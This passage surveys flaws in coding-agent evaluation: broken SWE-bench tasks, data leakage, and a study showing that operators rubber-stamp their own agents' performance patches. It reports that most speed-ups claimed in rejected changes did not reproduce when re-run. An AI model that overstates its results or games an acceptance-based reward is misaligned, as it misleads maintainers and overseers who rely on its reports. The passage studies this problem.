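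OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data as the reasons, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

Using maintainers' decisions as the measure instead has a problem, because the person who runs a coding agent often approves its work too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) followed 1,105 attempts by coding agents to make real software faster, and projects accepted 57 per cent of them. The agent's own operator had approved 81 per cent of the accepted changes from Codex, 84 per cent from Claude Code and 95 per cent from Cursor. Of 306 changes that operators approved for their own agents, 209 went through within an hour, and 97 per cent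 of those 209 had no human comment. The study also re-ran rejected changes, and most of the claimed speed-ups failed to appear. A hurried operator could approve a change with the same fault, so a reward based on acceptance would need to count independent reviews and measured improvements separately.
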